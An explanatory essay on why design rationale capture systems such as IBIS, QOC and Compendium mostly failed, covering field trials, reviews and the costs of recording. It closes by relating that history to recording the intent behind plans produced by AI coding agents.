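# Why design rationale capture mostly failed, and what that means for recording the intent behind AI decisions

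## What is design rationale, and how was it meant to be recorded?

Design rationale is the reasoning behind a design decision. It includes the question the designers faced, the options they considered, including those they rejected, and the arguments for and against each. Architects, engineers, programmers and planners all produce it as they work, mostly in conversation or in their heads. Since 1970 researchers have built notations and computer systems for *capture*, which means putting that reasoning into a lasting record that other people can use.

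Definitions of design rationale differ in scope. *What is Design Rationale?*, an undated page from the computer science department of Worcester Polytechnic Institute, describes it as "the whole story behind the design". Fischer, Lemke and colleagues, who had spent years building capture systems, argue in *Making Argumentation Serve Design* (1991) that a complete account is neither possible nor desirable. Designers settle some things without conscious thought as they draw or build. Many other questions have answers that any competent designer would find obvious, and writing everything down would take too much effort away from the design itself. The narrower definition is the realistic one, and it means that someone has to choose what to record.

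An example helps distinguish rationale from similar things. Suppose the team building a clinic's booking service must decide whether to erase deleted appointments at once, keep them for 30 days, or keep them forever. An insurer has 30 days to dispute a charge, and the clinic needs the appointment record to respond. The team also cares about patients' privacy and the cost of storage. It chooses 30 days because of the insurer's dispute period.

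The *intent* is what a person wants the decision to achieve, and the limits they want respected. In the clinic, it is something like "we must be able to answer the insurer, and we should not hold patients' data longer than that takes". It need not include the number 30. Writers on design often don't separate intent from the reasons for a decision. Luz, Grandi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Decoding Design Intent*, collected definitions of "design intent" from computer-aided design, software engineering and other fields, and found that the phrase sometimes meant what a designer wants to achieve and sometimes the reasons behind design decisions. Their own definition covers both. The distinction is useful because one person can hold the intent while somebody else picks the option and has the reasons for it.

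A *justification* is anything that can be said for a choice, by anyone, at any time. The *cause* is whatever led to the choice, which here was the insurer's dispute window. The team could truthfully tell an auditor that thirty days takes up less storage than forever, but that would only be a justification, because storage played no part in their decision. If a programmer had instead copied the figure of 30 from an earlier project and noticed the insurer's rule a week later, the service would behave identically and the written reason might be the same word for word, but the insurer's rule would be a justification rather than the cause.

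Last, a *log* records what happened, such as who changed the setting from 0 to 30, when, and after which messages. It can be complete without including any reason for the change.

### Wicked problems

The idea of writing down arguments as part of designing came from Horst Rittel, a professor of the science of design at Berkeley. He had belonged to the design methods movement, a group of mathematicians and engineers who from the late 1950s tried to replace the designer's craft with systematic procedure. *Making Design Rationale Matter* (Branham, Harrison and McCrickard) connects his break with that movement to the large planning failures and violent protests of the late 1960s. He explained his reasons most fully in an article written with the city planner Melvin Webber, based on a 1969 talk.

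Rittel and Webber (1973), in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning*, separate "tame" problems from "wicked" ones. In a tame problem, such as solving an equation or finding checkmate in five moves, the task is clear, and so is whether anyone has done it. Wicked problems include where to put a freeway and what to do about crime. They list ten properties of wicked problems, and the most important to their argument is that a wicked problem has no definitive formulation. If poverty is a problem of low income, for example, the cause could be a weak regional economy, poor schooling or ill health. Each diagnosis points to its own remedy, so whoever states the problem has largely chosen the solution.

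Several other properties follow from this or are closely related to it. Planners stop when they run out of time, money or patience, because the problem has no clear point at which it is solved. Answers are better or worse, never true or false, and people with different interests will judge them differently. A city cannot build a freeway to see how it works and then undo it. Unlike a scientist whose hypothesis fails, a planner has "no right to be wrong", because other people live with the result.

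So experts cannot first define such a problem and then compute the answer. Rittel and Webber grant that optimization methods work, but only after somebody has fixed the possible solutions, the constraints and the measure of success, and fixing those is the wicked part. They propose to treat planning as "an argumentative process", in which people form a picture of the problem and its solution at the same time, by making judgments and criticising them. If people work out the solution by arguing, a record of the work has to contain their arguments. The clinic's question is much smaller, but it shares a little of this character, because no calculation settles how much privacy is worth giving up to answer an insurer.

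Rittel's practical answer was the Issue-Based Information System (IBIS), which he and Werner Kunz published in 1970. Despite its name, IBIS was a method that needed no computer. Branham and colleagues quote its aims from the original paper, including to "assist in generating dispute" and to document "the state of discourse at any time". These aims were as much political as technical. Rittel wanted planning to be open to the people it affected, and a visible record of the dispute was a way to include them. Over the following decade, planners tried IBIS at the United Nations, the Commission of the European Communities, the West German parliament and two German federal offices, but none of the projects got past the pilot stage.

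One difficulty was keeping the records on paper. Fischer and colleagues recount how a group in Heidelberg, working with typewriters and word processors in 1979 and 1980, found a growing network of issues too laborious to keep in order and too easy to get wrong. The group then built MIKROPLIS, the first hypertext system for issues. Hypertext stores text in separate pieces that readers move between by following links, which suits a web of questions and replies well. Other tools followed in the late 1980s, including gIBIS, a graphical version of IBIS, and researchers in human-computer interaction took up the subject at about the same time.

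### What the record was for

By then the promised benefits had multiplied, and Fischer and colleagues group them into three kinds. Design rationale should help designers improve their own work, because writing an idea down makes them examine it. It should help them cooperate, by giving a group a common place to raise issues and letting more people criticise a decision. And it should help later designers understand earlier decisions. Without the reasons, a newcomer is likely to break a constraint that nobody can see or repeat an earlier mistake. In the clinic, a programmer who finds the 30-day setting two years later and wants to shorten it for privacy needs to know about the insurer first.

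Lee (1992), in *Design Rationale Management Research*, adds services that a computer might perform once the reasons were in a form it could process, such as tracking which decisions depend on which. Branham and colleagues cite a catalogue of thirteen purposes, from critical reflection to debugging and automation. They regard this growth as a drift away from Rittel. In their view, researchers had come to measure design rationale by time saved and by how well a computer could process it, and had forgotten the aim of opening up planning to the public.

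The benefits also reach different people at different times. The writer thinks more clearly right away, while the help with maintenance comes months or years later, usually to someone the writer doesn't know.

### The notations

Methods of recording design rationale differ in how much structure they require. Notes in ordinary prose are easy to write, but a computer of that period could do little more than store them. A fully formal description lets a program trace consequences, but people find it hard to write and read. Most of the well-known notations fall between these two. They fix the types of items and links but leave the content of each item in plain sentences. Stumpf (1997), in *Argumentation-based design rationale*, identifies three main notations built on argument: IBIS, QOC and the Decision Representation Language.

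IBIS has few parts, and people use them in a natural order.

1. Somebody raises an *issue*, a question that the group needs to deliberate.
2. People propose *positions*, which are possible answers. Positions may exclude one another.
3. People attach *arguments* to a position, each one supporting it or objecting to it.
4. The group reaches a *resolution*: it accepts some positions and rejects the others.

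Links then join one issue to another. In the original version an issue could be more general than another, similar to it, a replacement for it, or its successor in time or in logic. A drawing of the whole network, called an issue map, was meant to help people find their way about. The clinic's decision looks like this in IBIS:

- **Issue:** How long should the service keep a deleted appointment?
- **Position 1:** Erase it at once.
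  - *Supports:* Nothing remains that could reveal who saw which doctor.
  - *Objects:* The insurer can dispute a charge for 30 days, and the clinic would have no record to answer with.
- **Position 2:** Keep it for 30 days.
  - *Supports:* The record lasts as long as the insurer's dispute window.
  - *Objects:* A patient who deletes an appointment expects it to be gone.
- **Position 3:** Keep it for ever.
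  - *Supports:* The clinic can answer any dispute.
  - *Objects:* The risk to privacy never ends.
  - *Objects:* Storage grows without limit.
- **Resolution:** Accept position 2 and reject the others, because of the insurer.

The record follows the conversation, so if somebody at the meeting had asked whether patients may demand earlier erasure, the question would have become a new issue with its own positions, linked to the first.

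The answer of 30 days depends on which insurer the clinic deals with, but IBIS had no link for that kind of dependence, as Raymond McCall, one of Fischer's co-authors, pointed out in the late 1970s. In his variant, the Procedural Hierarchy of Issues, one issue *serves* another if the answer to the first influences the answer to the second. For example, "Which insurers do we work with?" would serve "How long do we keep deleted appointments?" McCall also counted every design question as an issue, even those that nobody debates, because an undebated answer can shape a debated one. His maps were close to trees, with the whole project as the root question, while IBIS maps tended to become tangled.

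QOC stands for Questions, Options and Criteria. Allan MacLean and three colleagues set it out in a 1991 paper, which AcaWiki's *Questions, Options, and Criteria* summarises. A *question* names a key issue in the design, and *options* are the possible answers to it. *Criteria* are the grounds for choosing among the options. An *assessment* links an option to a criterion, with a solid line if the option does well on it and a dashed line if it does badly. For the clinic, the question is again how long to keep a deleted appointment, and the assessments are as follows.

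| Option | Answers disputes within the insurer's 30 days | Protects patients' privacy | Keeps storage small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erase at once | dashed | solid | solid |
| Keep for 30 days (chosen) | solid | dashed | solid |
| Keep for ever | solid | dashed | dashed |

The layout shows that keeping appointments for ever does no better than keeping them for 30 days on any criterion, and worse on storage, which readers of the IBIS version have to work out for themselves. The real choice was therefore between 30 days and immediate erasure, which meant weighing the insurer's rule against privacy. That rule also appears only once in this layout, at the head of a column, whereas IBIS repeats it in different forms under all three positions. If the window changed to 60 days, a reader would know which column to check.

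But the lines alone do not determine the choice, because immediate erasure and 30 days each have two solid lines and one dashed line. The team gave the insurer more weight than privacy, so it preferred 30 days. A drawing with only two kinds of line cannot show that weighting, so somebody has to add it in words. The storage column also looks as important as the insurer's, though storage had no part in the choice. A reader who has only the diagram can see every justification but cannot tell which one led to the decision.

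According to AcaWiki, MacLean and his colleagues saw IBIS as recording a discussion as it happens, which may make the arguments less coherent and succinct. They meant QOC to condense that history into the parts that matter for the logic, with criteria that designers can arrive at afterwards, on reflection. Designers therefore make a QOC diagram alongside the design, and it need not match the order or even the content of what anyone said at the time. This makes the record clearer, but it may also make the reasoning look tidier than it was.

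*Decision Representation Language (DRL) and Its Support Environment* (Lee, 1989) goes further by making goals separate objects, which a team can divide into subgoals, weigh and argue about. DRL also treats every link as a claim, so someone can dispute whether 30 days satisfies the insurer as well as the choice of 30 days itself.

At the 1992 workshop that Lee reported on, the computer scientist Tom Gruber distinguished three ways of producing the content for these notations. Designers can enter it as they deliberate, but the notation has to be simple enough not to interrupt their thinking. Somebody can reconstruct it later, for example from a video of the meetings. This forces reflection, but many people lack the resources to do it. Or a program can generate it from a formal description of the field, which takes a lot of work to set up but no further work from the user.

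### Why the question has come back

Programmers now hand much of their work to *coding agents*, AI systems that plan and carry out changes to software, editing files and running commands themselves. Before it acts, an agent can set out a *plan* of the steps and choices it proposes, which a person may approve, change or reject. If the clinic asks an agent to add a delete button, the plan might run to several pages and include, in one line, a step to purge deleted appointments after 30 days. Once a manager approves the plan, the clinic has a retention policy, though perhaps nobody there has asked the question, looked at the other two options or thought about the insurer.

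Storey (2026), in *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt*, describes a student team that was building software quickly and got stuck in the eighth week. Simple changes broke things in unexpected places, and no member could explain why the team had made certain design decisions. She calls a lack of recorded goals, constraints and reasons *intent debt*, and suggests that design rationale, along with specifications and tests, may become critical again as AI writes more of the code. One classroom story is thin evidence, and she notes that teams failed to write down their decisions long before AI. Her stronger point is that an AI system can produce code faster than a team can understand it.

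Other researchers have returned to the old notations' central idea. *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (2026) presents a programming assistant that draws on the design rationale tradition. It prompts the programmer for decisions and keeps each one as a separate item in an editable record. Otherwise, the decisions would be hard to find among successive revisions of loosely structured plans.

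An agent automatically leaves a record called a *session log*, which stores the conversation and actions of the person and the agent. *Making Software Meaningful* (2026) calls such a trace "detailed but semantically thin". A reader can find every command in it and still not know whether the agent made a change to test a hypothesis or formed the hypothesis afterward.

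## What happened when the systems were used in real work?

Rittel's paper version of IBIS never got past pilot projects. Software later took over the typing and redrawing, and from the late 1980s a few companies tried the method in their ordinary work. The best-documented trials involve three related programs: gIBIS, a research prototype; QuestMap, the commercial product that followed it; and Compendium, a free program that built on QuestMap's features. Most accounts come from people who built the programs or taught others to use them, which makes their praise somewhat less reliable and their admissions of failure more credible.

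### gIBIS and the NCR study

Jeff Conklin and Michael Begeman built gIBIS in the 1980s at MCC, a research consortium of American technology companies. The best-known industrial trial took place at NCR, a maker of computers and cash registers. *A Process-Oriented Approach to Design Rationale* (Conklin and Burgess Yakemovic, 1991) describes how a team can record its arguments as it makes decisions.

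*Hypermedia Support for Argumentation-Based Rationale* (Buckingham Shum, Selvin and colleagues, 2005), a history of these tools by several of the people who made them, calls the NCR result a "limited success". Conklin is a co-author, so this is partly his own verdict. The result encouraged him and others enough to turn the prototype into a commercial product. Other researchers cited the study for its warnings. Horner and Atwood (2006), in *Design Rationale: The Rationale and the Barriers*, cite it for the principle that designers should concentrate on solving the problem, not on capturing their decisions. Hooey and Foyle (2007), in *Requirements for a Design Rationale Capture Tool to Support NASA's Complex Systems*, cite it for the point that capture tools often change the way designers work. The trial is good evidence that a working team could use IBIS, but one company's experience, reported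 with the tool's inventor as an author, can't establish how many other teams would have done the same.

### QuestMap at two companies

Conklin's firm, Corporate Memory Systems, first sold its product as CM/1 and later renamed it QuestMap. The product combined the IBIS notation with groupware, software that lets several people work on the same material over a network. Two of its customers had very different experiences.

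About 50 people in the Environmental Affairs division of Southern California Edison, an electric utility, used QuestMap continuously for ten years, according to Conklin's summary in *Dedicated to Building Shared Understanding of Wicked Problems*, a list of his articles from the CogNexus Institute, which he founded. The group combined the software with Dialogue Mapping, Conklin's technique for running meetings, in which a facilitator draws the IBIS map on a shared screen while people talk. Conklin concedes that some of QuestMap's features were hard for new users to master, and that such features often cause attempts to introduce new collaboration software to fail.

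People in an ordinary corporate division used QuestMap for ten years, which is too long for novelty to explain, so they evidently found the practice worth continuing. Their continued use doesn't show whether the division made better decisions, or whether anybody went back to the old maps. The case was also unusual, since Buckingham Shum and colleagues write of only "a few isolated cases" in which people used QuestMap heavily over a long period.

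The other customer was NYNEX, the telephone company for the northeastern United States, which later became part of Verizon. Albert Selvin worked in its research arm and later helped create Compendium. His paper *The paradox of the "practice level" in collaborative design rationale* (Selvin, 2008) is the most informative of the field reports because it describes in detail how a method he believed in failed to spread.

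In early 1992 Conklin and his colleagues gave Selvin's laboratory a two-day workshop. Groups of two and three mapped the laboratory's current disputes, and some people with apparently opposed views found that both were possible answers to a larger question. The staff also had a practical reason to want the software, which would give them a searchable archive. Their design projects ran for months, and teams had to hunt for earlier ideas through stacks of easel paper.

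Over the following weeks a small group added to shared maps over the network, mostly working alone. People stopped adding to some maps after a few contributions. Other maps grew so large that it was hard to find where to read or add anything, and in some cases people just contradicted one another in long chains. Within a few months people had stopped using the software this way. Several other members of the laboratory tried mapping live meetings, but they fell behind the conversation and gave up.

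Small groups did better when everyone watched the screen and checked each item as it was entered. A report in the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's on one of Conklin's workshops mentions a related doubt about whether Dialogue Mapping would be useful at all outside face-to-face meetings.

Selvin and his colleague Maarten Sierhuis therefore changed their approach. They prepared templates of questions for common tasks, such as describing a business process, and did the mapping themselves while the client's staff talked. In one early project, they helped a human resources team plan a single phone number that employees could call for help. Team members said afterwards that they had listened to each other more closely than before. A small software team that built a forecasting tool managed all its work this way for a couple of years and built up a large store of models, issues and reasons. Over several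 years, Selvin, Sierhuis and their colleagues ran hundreds of sessions across dozens of projects, and demand grew until the company had to hire an outside firm and train that firm's consultants in the method.

They also trained several dozen employees in two-day classes, hoping the skill would spread, but it didn't. Most trainees tried mapping in a meeting or two, got stuck and stopped. A few used it for a whole project but never again. The clients were happy with the sessions but showed little interest in learning to run them. NYNEX's staff thus accepted the meetings but not the work of recording them, a difference that would not have shown up in a simple count of "users".

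### Compendium and HyperIBIS

Selvin's group wanted better access to QuestMap's underlying database and richer kinds of diagram. The vendor saw plain IBIS mapping as its main market and declined to extend the product, so in 1998 the group began writing its own program, Compendium. QuestMap eventually left the market, which Buckingham Shum and colleagues attribute to "market pressures". Small software products often disappear this way, so QuestMap's withdrawal is little evidence of whether the maps helped anybody.

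By the end of 2005, according to the same authors, people had used Compendium on more than 100 projects over ten years. That period begins before the program existed, so the count must include work done with QuestMap. One project was a company-wide assessment of the risks from the year 2000 computer bug, done under severe time pressure. The team filled in an IBIS template with the company's experts to draw out what they knew, then exported the result as a data-flow diagram and a written specification. The participants got documents they needed anyway, without extra writing. In a NASA project on mission planning, researchers linked the maps to video of meetings held by a simulated Mars crew. A scientist on the support team could click on an argument and watch the discussion that led up to it.

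Buckingham Shum and colleagues counted just over 3,500 downloads of Compendium by 2005, and Selvin counted more than 40,000 by June 2008. But a download shows only that someone was curious, and Selvin reports that growth in the core practice, mapping a live discussion for a group, was still "somewhere between slow and nonexistent". The project's online discussion group had 1,141 members at the time. Compendium had also lost its sponsors at Verizon after a series of mergers and staff changes, and the Open University in Britain had taken over its development.

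Beginners sometimes succeeded. In *Rearchitecting a Software Platform*, Kim (2002) describes using Dialogue Mapping on a consulting project for a small online gaming company in San Francisco. He had little experience with the technique but found it extremely valuable and believed it had significantly influenced the outcome. His report is typical of the favourable evidence because it comes from one enthusiastic person on one project, and we can't know how the project would have gone without the maps. Buckingham Shum and colleagues acknowledge that their field evidence is "often anecdotal" and explain that many practitioners have no interest in writing research papers. Successes may have gone unreported as a result, but failures could equally have, since a consultant has even less reason to write up a project where the method failed.

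Another group of users was openly critical. In 1997 Isenmann and Reuter published their reflections on HyperIBIS, a hypertext version of Rittel's method, under the title "IBIS—a convincing concept…but a lousy instrument?" A designer can agree with Rittel that design consists largely of argument and still find that typing the arguments into a network of labelled boxes is a poor way to work.

### What the reviewers found

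In 1994, Simon Buckingham Shum and Nick Hammond published an early review of design rationale research, subtitled "what use at what cost?" They looked for evidence that notations such as IBIS and QOC were usable, meaning that designers could work with them, and useful, meaning that the work was worthwhile. Buckingham Shum and later colleagues wrote that the evidence on both points was weak, considering how much effort had gone into building systems. In his own laboratory studies, Buckingham Shum video-recorded software designers learning QOC on paper and described when the notation seemed to help them and when it got in their way. The results were mixed, and because these designers were new to QOC, the studies can't settle how experienced designers would fare over a long project.

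Little had changed by the next decade. Horner and Atwood asked why so many more papers described design rationale systems than reported successes with them. Burge (2008), in *Design rationale: Researching under uncertainty*, surveyed the existing evaluations and concluded that many systems, perhaps most, had received little or no empirical testing. Few researchers had studied what practitioners needed. Burge still considered it an open question, after more than 30 years of research in the field, whether a record's value would justify the effort of collecting it.

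Branham and colleagues concluded in 2010 that the basic claims for design rationale, that it is useful and that people can use it, remained unsubstantiated. By their account, Rittel tried IBIS in three extensive pilot studies, in real planning work, before publishing the first papers on it, but his successors put most of their effort into building new systems. When they tested a system at all, they usually did so in a laboratory, and their field tests were often informal. Branham and colleagues mention a few longer field trials, but say that laboratory studies vastly outnumbered them.

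These reviews agree closely, but they are not independent. Branham and colleagues rely on Burge and on Buckingham Shum for some main points, and Buckingham Shum helped write both the 1994 review and the 2005 history. Their agreement is stronger evidence for the claim that researchers rarely tested their systems, which anyone can check by reading the papers, than for claims about what happened inside companies.

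### What practising architects reported

Researchers have also surveyed practitioners who may never have heard of IBIS. In *A Survey of Architecture Design Rationale*, Tang, Ali Babar and colleagues (2008) questioned software architects, who decide the overall structure of a program. The survey was meant to test a common belief that architects don't document their reasons because they don't see why reasons matter.

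The researchers invited their industry contacts and their present and former students, who passed the invitation on to others. Of 547 people invited, 127 replied, and 81 of these gave complete replies and had enough experience. These 81 had worked in information technology for 17 years on average, and about two-thirds lived in Australasia. They rated how often they reasoned about their design choices on a scale from 1 (never) to 5 (always), and 72 chose 4 or 5. On the same scale, 65 chose 4 or 5 for how often they considered alternative designs. On a similar scale, 69 chose 4 or 5 for how important design rationale was for justifying a choice.

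Tang and colleagues also asked architects to rate the importance of nine kinds of reason. The table shows the share who chose 4 or 5 for each.

| Kind of reason | Rated 4 or 5 for importance |
|---|---|
| Benefits of the design | 90% |
| Constraints on the design | 88% |
| Certainty that the design would work | 85% |
| Costs | 78% |
| Certainty that the team could build it | 77% |
| Assumptions | 74% |
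| Complexity | 72% |
| Trade-offs between alternatives | 64% |
| Weaknesses of the design | 62% |

Most architects thought every item important, but the two at the bottom are the ones IBIS and QOC exist to record. An architect who cares most about a design's benefits and constraints can explain why it is good, but will leave out much of what a later reader would need to reconsider the decision. Hooey and Foyle found the same gap at NASA, where designers rarely documented the ideas they had considered and rejected, although knowing why something was left out is often more informative than knowing why it was included.

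The architects agreed that documentation was important but reported barriers to doing it, so ignorance of its value is a poor explanation for missing records, at least in this group. But people who answer a long questionnaire about design rationale probably care about it more than their colleagues do, and Tang and colleagues limit their results to architects like those in the sample. The answers are also self-reports. An architect may sincerely but wrongly believe that she always weighs alternatives, and nobody compared the answers with the architects' documents.

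### In what sense did design rationale fail?

Saying that design rationale capture "mostly failed" could mean that few people adopted the systems, that people adopted them but later stopped using them, or that the systems turned out to be useless. The evidence for each is quite different.

Low adoption is the best-supported claim, although nobody has counted users across industry. Buckingham Shum and colleagues, who built such tools and had reason to report wide use, begin their history by accepting that systematic management of design rationale was not yet common practice in software engineering. Hooey and Foyle, who interviewed experienced designers at NASA and in industry, wrote in 2007 that detailed rationale was "still rarely produced in practice". Branham and colleagues said the same of industry in 2010. There were rare exceptions, including Southern California Edison and, later, engineers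 at Rolls-Royce who used a tool descended from IBIS, so it would be wrong to say that design rationale capture failed completely.

This verdict applies to the notations and the software. Designers may still have written down their reasons, because architects can put them in specifications, emails and ordinary documents without using a design rationale system. Tang and colleagues' respondents had plenty of design reasons to record, and a count of QuestMap licences would not have included them.

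Abandonment is also well documented, but mostly at one company. Selvin saw the same pattern in 1992 and for years afterwards, among researchers, software engineers and trainees from elsewhere in the business. The pattern describes individuals better than organisations, since few organisations adopted the tools widely enough to abandon them. Sometimes use ended for reasons that had little to do with the method, such as staff changing jobs, companies merging or a small vendor's product disappearing. The NYNEX laboratory stopped sharing its software over its network within months, but Edison's staff used the same software for a decade, so the software alone can't explain why people gave up.

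Nobody has shown that the records were useless. To show that, researchers would have to find teams that kept good records and consulted them, and show that they did no better than teams without records. In the clinic example, researchers could ask programmers to shorten the period for which the booking service keeps deleted appointments. They would give only half of the programmers the IBIS record along with the code, then count how many in each group broke the insurer's rule. The reviewers found few empirical tests of any kind, let alone comparisons over the months or years that real maintenance takes.

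Because the systems were rarely tested, the evidence for them is as weak as the evidence against them. The favourable reports from NCR, Edison and NYNEX come largely from the tools' advocates, and the benefits that Selvin and Kim describe arose mainly during the work itself, when people listened better or found a question they had been missing. These reports give some reason to think that mapping an argument can help the people in the room, but they are much weaker evidence that a stranger will benefit from the map years later. The people who gave up do not provide evidence against that later benefit either. Most of the trainees at NYNEX stopped after a meeting or two, while they were still struggling to make a record and long before anybody could have needed one.

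## What did recording cost, and who bore the cost?

Something about the work of recording put the NYNEX trainees off early. *Capture cost* is the time and attention that recording takes from the person who does it. Most of it is mental, some is social, and a small part is typing. Nearly all of it falls on people who will probably never read the record.

### Four tasks for every idea

In the early 1990s, researchers knew about the effort of using notations like QOC mainly from anecdotes. In *Analysing the Usability of a Design Rationale Notation* (1995), Buckingham Shum used his two laboratory studies of QOC to find out where the effort went. From his video recordings he identified four tasks, which he and his colleagues later named unbundling, classification, naming and structuring.

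Suppose someone at the clinic says, "If we wipe it straight away we've got nothing to show the insurer, so let's just hang on to it for a month." This takes about five seconds to say. A colleague who wants to record it in QOC has to do the following.

1. *Unbundling* means separating ideas that the speaker has run together. This sentence contains two options (erase at once, keep for a month), a ground for choosing between them (having something to show the insurer) and a judgment of each option on that ground. The question that the options answer, how long to keep a deleted appointment, isn't in the sentence at all.
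2. *Classification* means deciding whether each piece is a question, an option or a criterion. "Nothing to show the insurer" sounds like an objection, but QOC has no objections. The colleague has to turn it round into a criterion.
3. *Naming* means finding a label that is short but will still make sense later. "Insurer" is too vague. "Answers disputes within the insurer's 30 days" is better, but the speaker said "a month", so the colleague has to know or ask whether that meant 30 days.
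4. *Structuring* means linking the new pieces to what is already there. The colleague draws a dashed line from immediate erasure to the insurer criterion and a solid line from the 30-day option. If privacy is already on the diagram, someone also has to decide how each option does on privacy, which the speaker never mentioned.

These tasks overlap. Trouble finding a name often means that the piece still contains two ideas or belongs in a different class. The colleague then has to go back and split or reclassify it, and in the meantime two more people have spoken.

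Buckingham Shum and colleagues think this effort should surprise nobody. These notations are supposed to deepen people's understanding by making them express what they know in a strict form, so the effort and the benefit come from the same activity. For example, a colleague who asks whether "a month" means 30 days may prevent a mistake. A tool that removed all of the effort might therefore remove some of the benefit to the designers, though a later reader would still have the record.

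Sutcliffe and Ryan (1997), in *Assessing the usability and efficiency of Design Rationale*, measured how much of a group's attention the QOC notation can take up. They spent about twenty minutes teaching it to roughly a dozen software designers from one company. The group then had fifteen minutes to sketch a safety device for a gas jet, with one member writing at a whiteboard while the rest called out ideas. The researchers sorted the transcript by topic and found that the largest share of the talk, 31%, was about QOC itself. Requirements such as safety and cost took 29%, and alternative designs took 24%.

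Some of that talk was about classification. For instance, the designers could not agree whether handling a power failure was an option or a criterion. They also wanted to record that a year of software work might not be worthwhile for a contract of that size. They saw no way to express this in QOC and settled for criteria about low product cost and low development cost. These criteria left out the comparison with the size of the contract, which was the point of the remark.

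Six of the designers afterwards rated the exercise from 1 to 7. On average, they gave QOC 5 for ease of learning but only 2.2 for whether their diagram included the relevant options and criteria. They had understood the rules and still found them hard to apply. Eight months later, none of the seven who replied had used QOC again, and none expected to. Most said they had had no opportunity, since they mostly added features to existing programs, and no manager had encouraged them to use it. Most did use other design methods, so they did not dislike methods in general.

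Twenty minutes of teaching is very little, and Sutcliffe and Ryan attribute much of the talk about QOC to its novelty. The 31% figure is therefore best read as the effort needed for a first attempt. Practised designers would presumably need less, though most of the NYNEX trainees never became practised.

### Interrupting people who are thinking hard

Fischer and colleagues describe a problem with recording that better teaching might not solve. In 1985 Raymond McCall taught two undergraduate design studios in Colorado, each with about 20 students, and asked them to record their reasons in his own variant of IBIS as they designed a neighbourhood shopping centre. This worked well until the students started drawing actual buildings. From then on he found it practically impossible to get them to record anything.

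To check whether his teaching or the project was at fault, McCall asked two other students to document a group of five in a housing studio taught by a nationally known architect, without telling them what he expected to happen. They produced 175 pages, but the record again stopped soon after the drawing began, because the designers became unable or unwilling to talk to the people documenting them. This trial is more informative than the first because the designers stopped even though they only had to explain themselves to someone else and didn't have to write anything.

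They were still reasoning. McCall also videotaped students thinking aloud as they designed. One, who spent ten weeks on a house, said that he could not think in terms of issues and answers while designing. A sentence-by-sentence comparison of his words with the notation showed that he had been doing so. When he saw the tapes, he agreed and was very surprised.

Fischer and colleagues explain this using a distinction from Donald Schön, who studied how professionals think as they work. *Knowing in action* is skilled work that people do without watching themselves, and *reflection in action* is the deliberate thinking that takes over when something unexpected happens. Drawing a floor plan is mostly knowing in action, while recording an argument requires reflection, so trying to do both at once can disrupt the drawing. The evidence comes from informal studies of students, so it can't show how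 often professionals have the same trouble, but the pattern recurred in every later course McCall's department taught.

The tapes preserved the reasoning that the students couldn't write down. Someone then had to transcribe the tapes and work out which issue each remark belonged to, so taping only delayed the work and shifted it to another person.

Horner and Atwood add that few moments in a project are good for recording. Designers in a familiar situation see nothing worth explaining, because they are doing what they always do. When the situation is unfamiliar, they have plenty to explain but need all their attention for the problem.

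Fischer and colleagues tried to solve the problem by presenting arguments only when a designer had run into trouble. Their kitchen design program, JANUS, displayed a message if, for example, the sink, stove and refrigerator were too far apart. The designer could click on the message to read the arguments for and against the rule. People who tried it said the messages reminded them of rules they had forgotten, though they often ignored the messages in the middle of a task. JANUS contained only the arguments its makers had entered, and designers could not add their own. It made arguments easier to read when they were relevant, but it did not reduce the work of writing them.

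### Structure that comes too early

A notation with fixed types also makes people classify an idea before they know what it is. In *Formality Considered Harmful*, Shipman and Marshall (1999) discuss this problem, premature structure, in many kinds of software that depend on users to organise information formally. Suppose someone at the clinic asks, "What about patients who move abroad?" The remark might turn out to be an objection to keeping the data for 30 days, a separate issue about which country's law applies, or nothing important. If the person recording it immediately files it as an objection, the group may never consider the legal question, and reclassifying the remark later takes more work.

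Sometimes the structure doesn't suit how designers are working. In Buckingham Shum's second study, designers developed a single complicated option in depth and changed it as they went. QOC is designed for comparing several separate options, and he concluded that it was inappropriate for this way of working. Many programmers work like this. A programmer building the clinic's delete button might revise one design twenty times without ever having several designs to compare. To fill in a QOC diagram, she would have to invent alternatives she had never considered.

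One remedy is *incremental formalization*, in which designers jot down informal notes as they work and put them into a formal structure afterwards. This protects their concentration but requires a second round of work. Horner and Atwood point out that people who record their reasons separately from the design work may have forgotten what they considered, and that the right people may not be available.

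If nobody does the second round, the reader has to do the work. The easiest form of capture is to film every meeting and do nothing else, but Buckingham Shum and colleagues reject this because it would not produce a useful archive. A programmer who wants to know why deleted appointments last 30 days will not watch forty hours of video. Horner and Atwood argue more generally that reducing the work for designers often shifts it to later readers, who may be unable to use the record because it is incomplete or wrong.

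### Reasons that people prefer not to write down

Horner and Atwood also describe reasons that people leave out on purpose. A company may not want its competitors to learn how it makes decisions. Officials may expect political opponents to use their deliberations against them. Employees who bypass official procedure to get their work done have a motive not to document that, and many designers don't want others to scrutinize their reasoning after a project goes badly.

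In the clinic, the team might have taken the insurer's deadline seriously only because a receptionist erased an appointment the year before and the clinic lost a dispute over it. Everyone at the meeting knows this. Writing it down would help a later programmer see how much the deadline matters, but it would also put a colleague's mistake on permanent record, so the team writes only "insurer's dispute period".

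Horner and Atwood mention people who say nothing because they disagree but don't want a confrontation. Colleagues may understand that the silence means disagreement, but a record of the arguments won't show it.

Horner and Atwood base these points on earlier research and on reasoning, and they give no figures for how often people hold reasons back. Such figures would be hard to get, since people who conceal a reason have little cause to admit it to a researcher. A quicker or simpler notation would not help, because writers are worried about what might happen to them afterwards. Horner and Atwood recommend building privacy controls into the tools. These would make some people more candid, but a record that only a few people may open is less likely to reach a stranger who needs it. Rittel wanted IBIS to bring disputes into the open, and that openness gave some participants a reason to avoid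 it.

### Who pays and who benefits

In the 1980s companies spent heavily on software for groups, which researchers call computer-supported cooperative work (CSCW), and were repeatedly disappointed. Jonathan Grudin worked at MCC, the consortium where Conklin and Begeman built gIBIS. In *Why CSCW Applications Fail*, Grudin (1988) argues that this software often failed because the people who did the extra work were not the ones who benefited from it.

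His main example is an automatic meeting scheduler. A manager enters a list of names, and the program searches their electronic calendars for an hour when everyone is free. The manager benefits, but the program works only if everyone keeps their calendar up to date. At that time, mostly managers with secretaries did so. Their subordinates had no other use for an electronic calendar and left it empty, so the program would treat all their hours as free and book meetings that clashed with their real commitments.

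Grudin thinks that ordering everyone to use a single program, such as a calendar, seldom works. A company that buys a large computer system will retrain or replace staff to make it succeed, but it won't do that for one application with a modest benefit. He says sensible companies funded such products because the managers who approved them could easily imagine the benefit to people like themselves and overlooked the work that other people would have to do.

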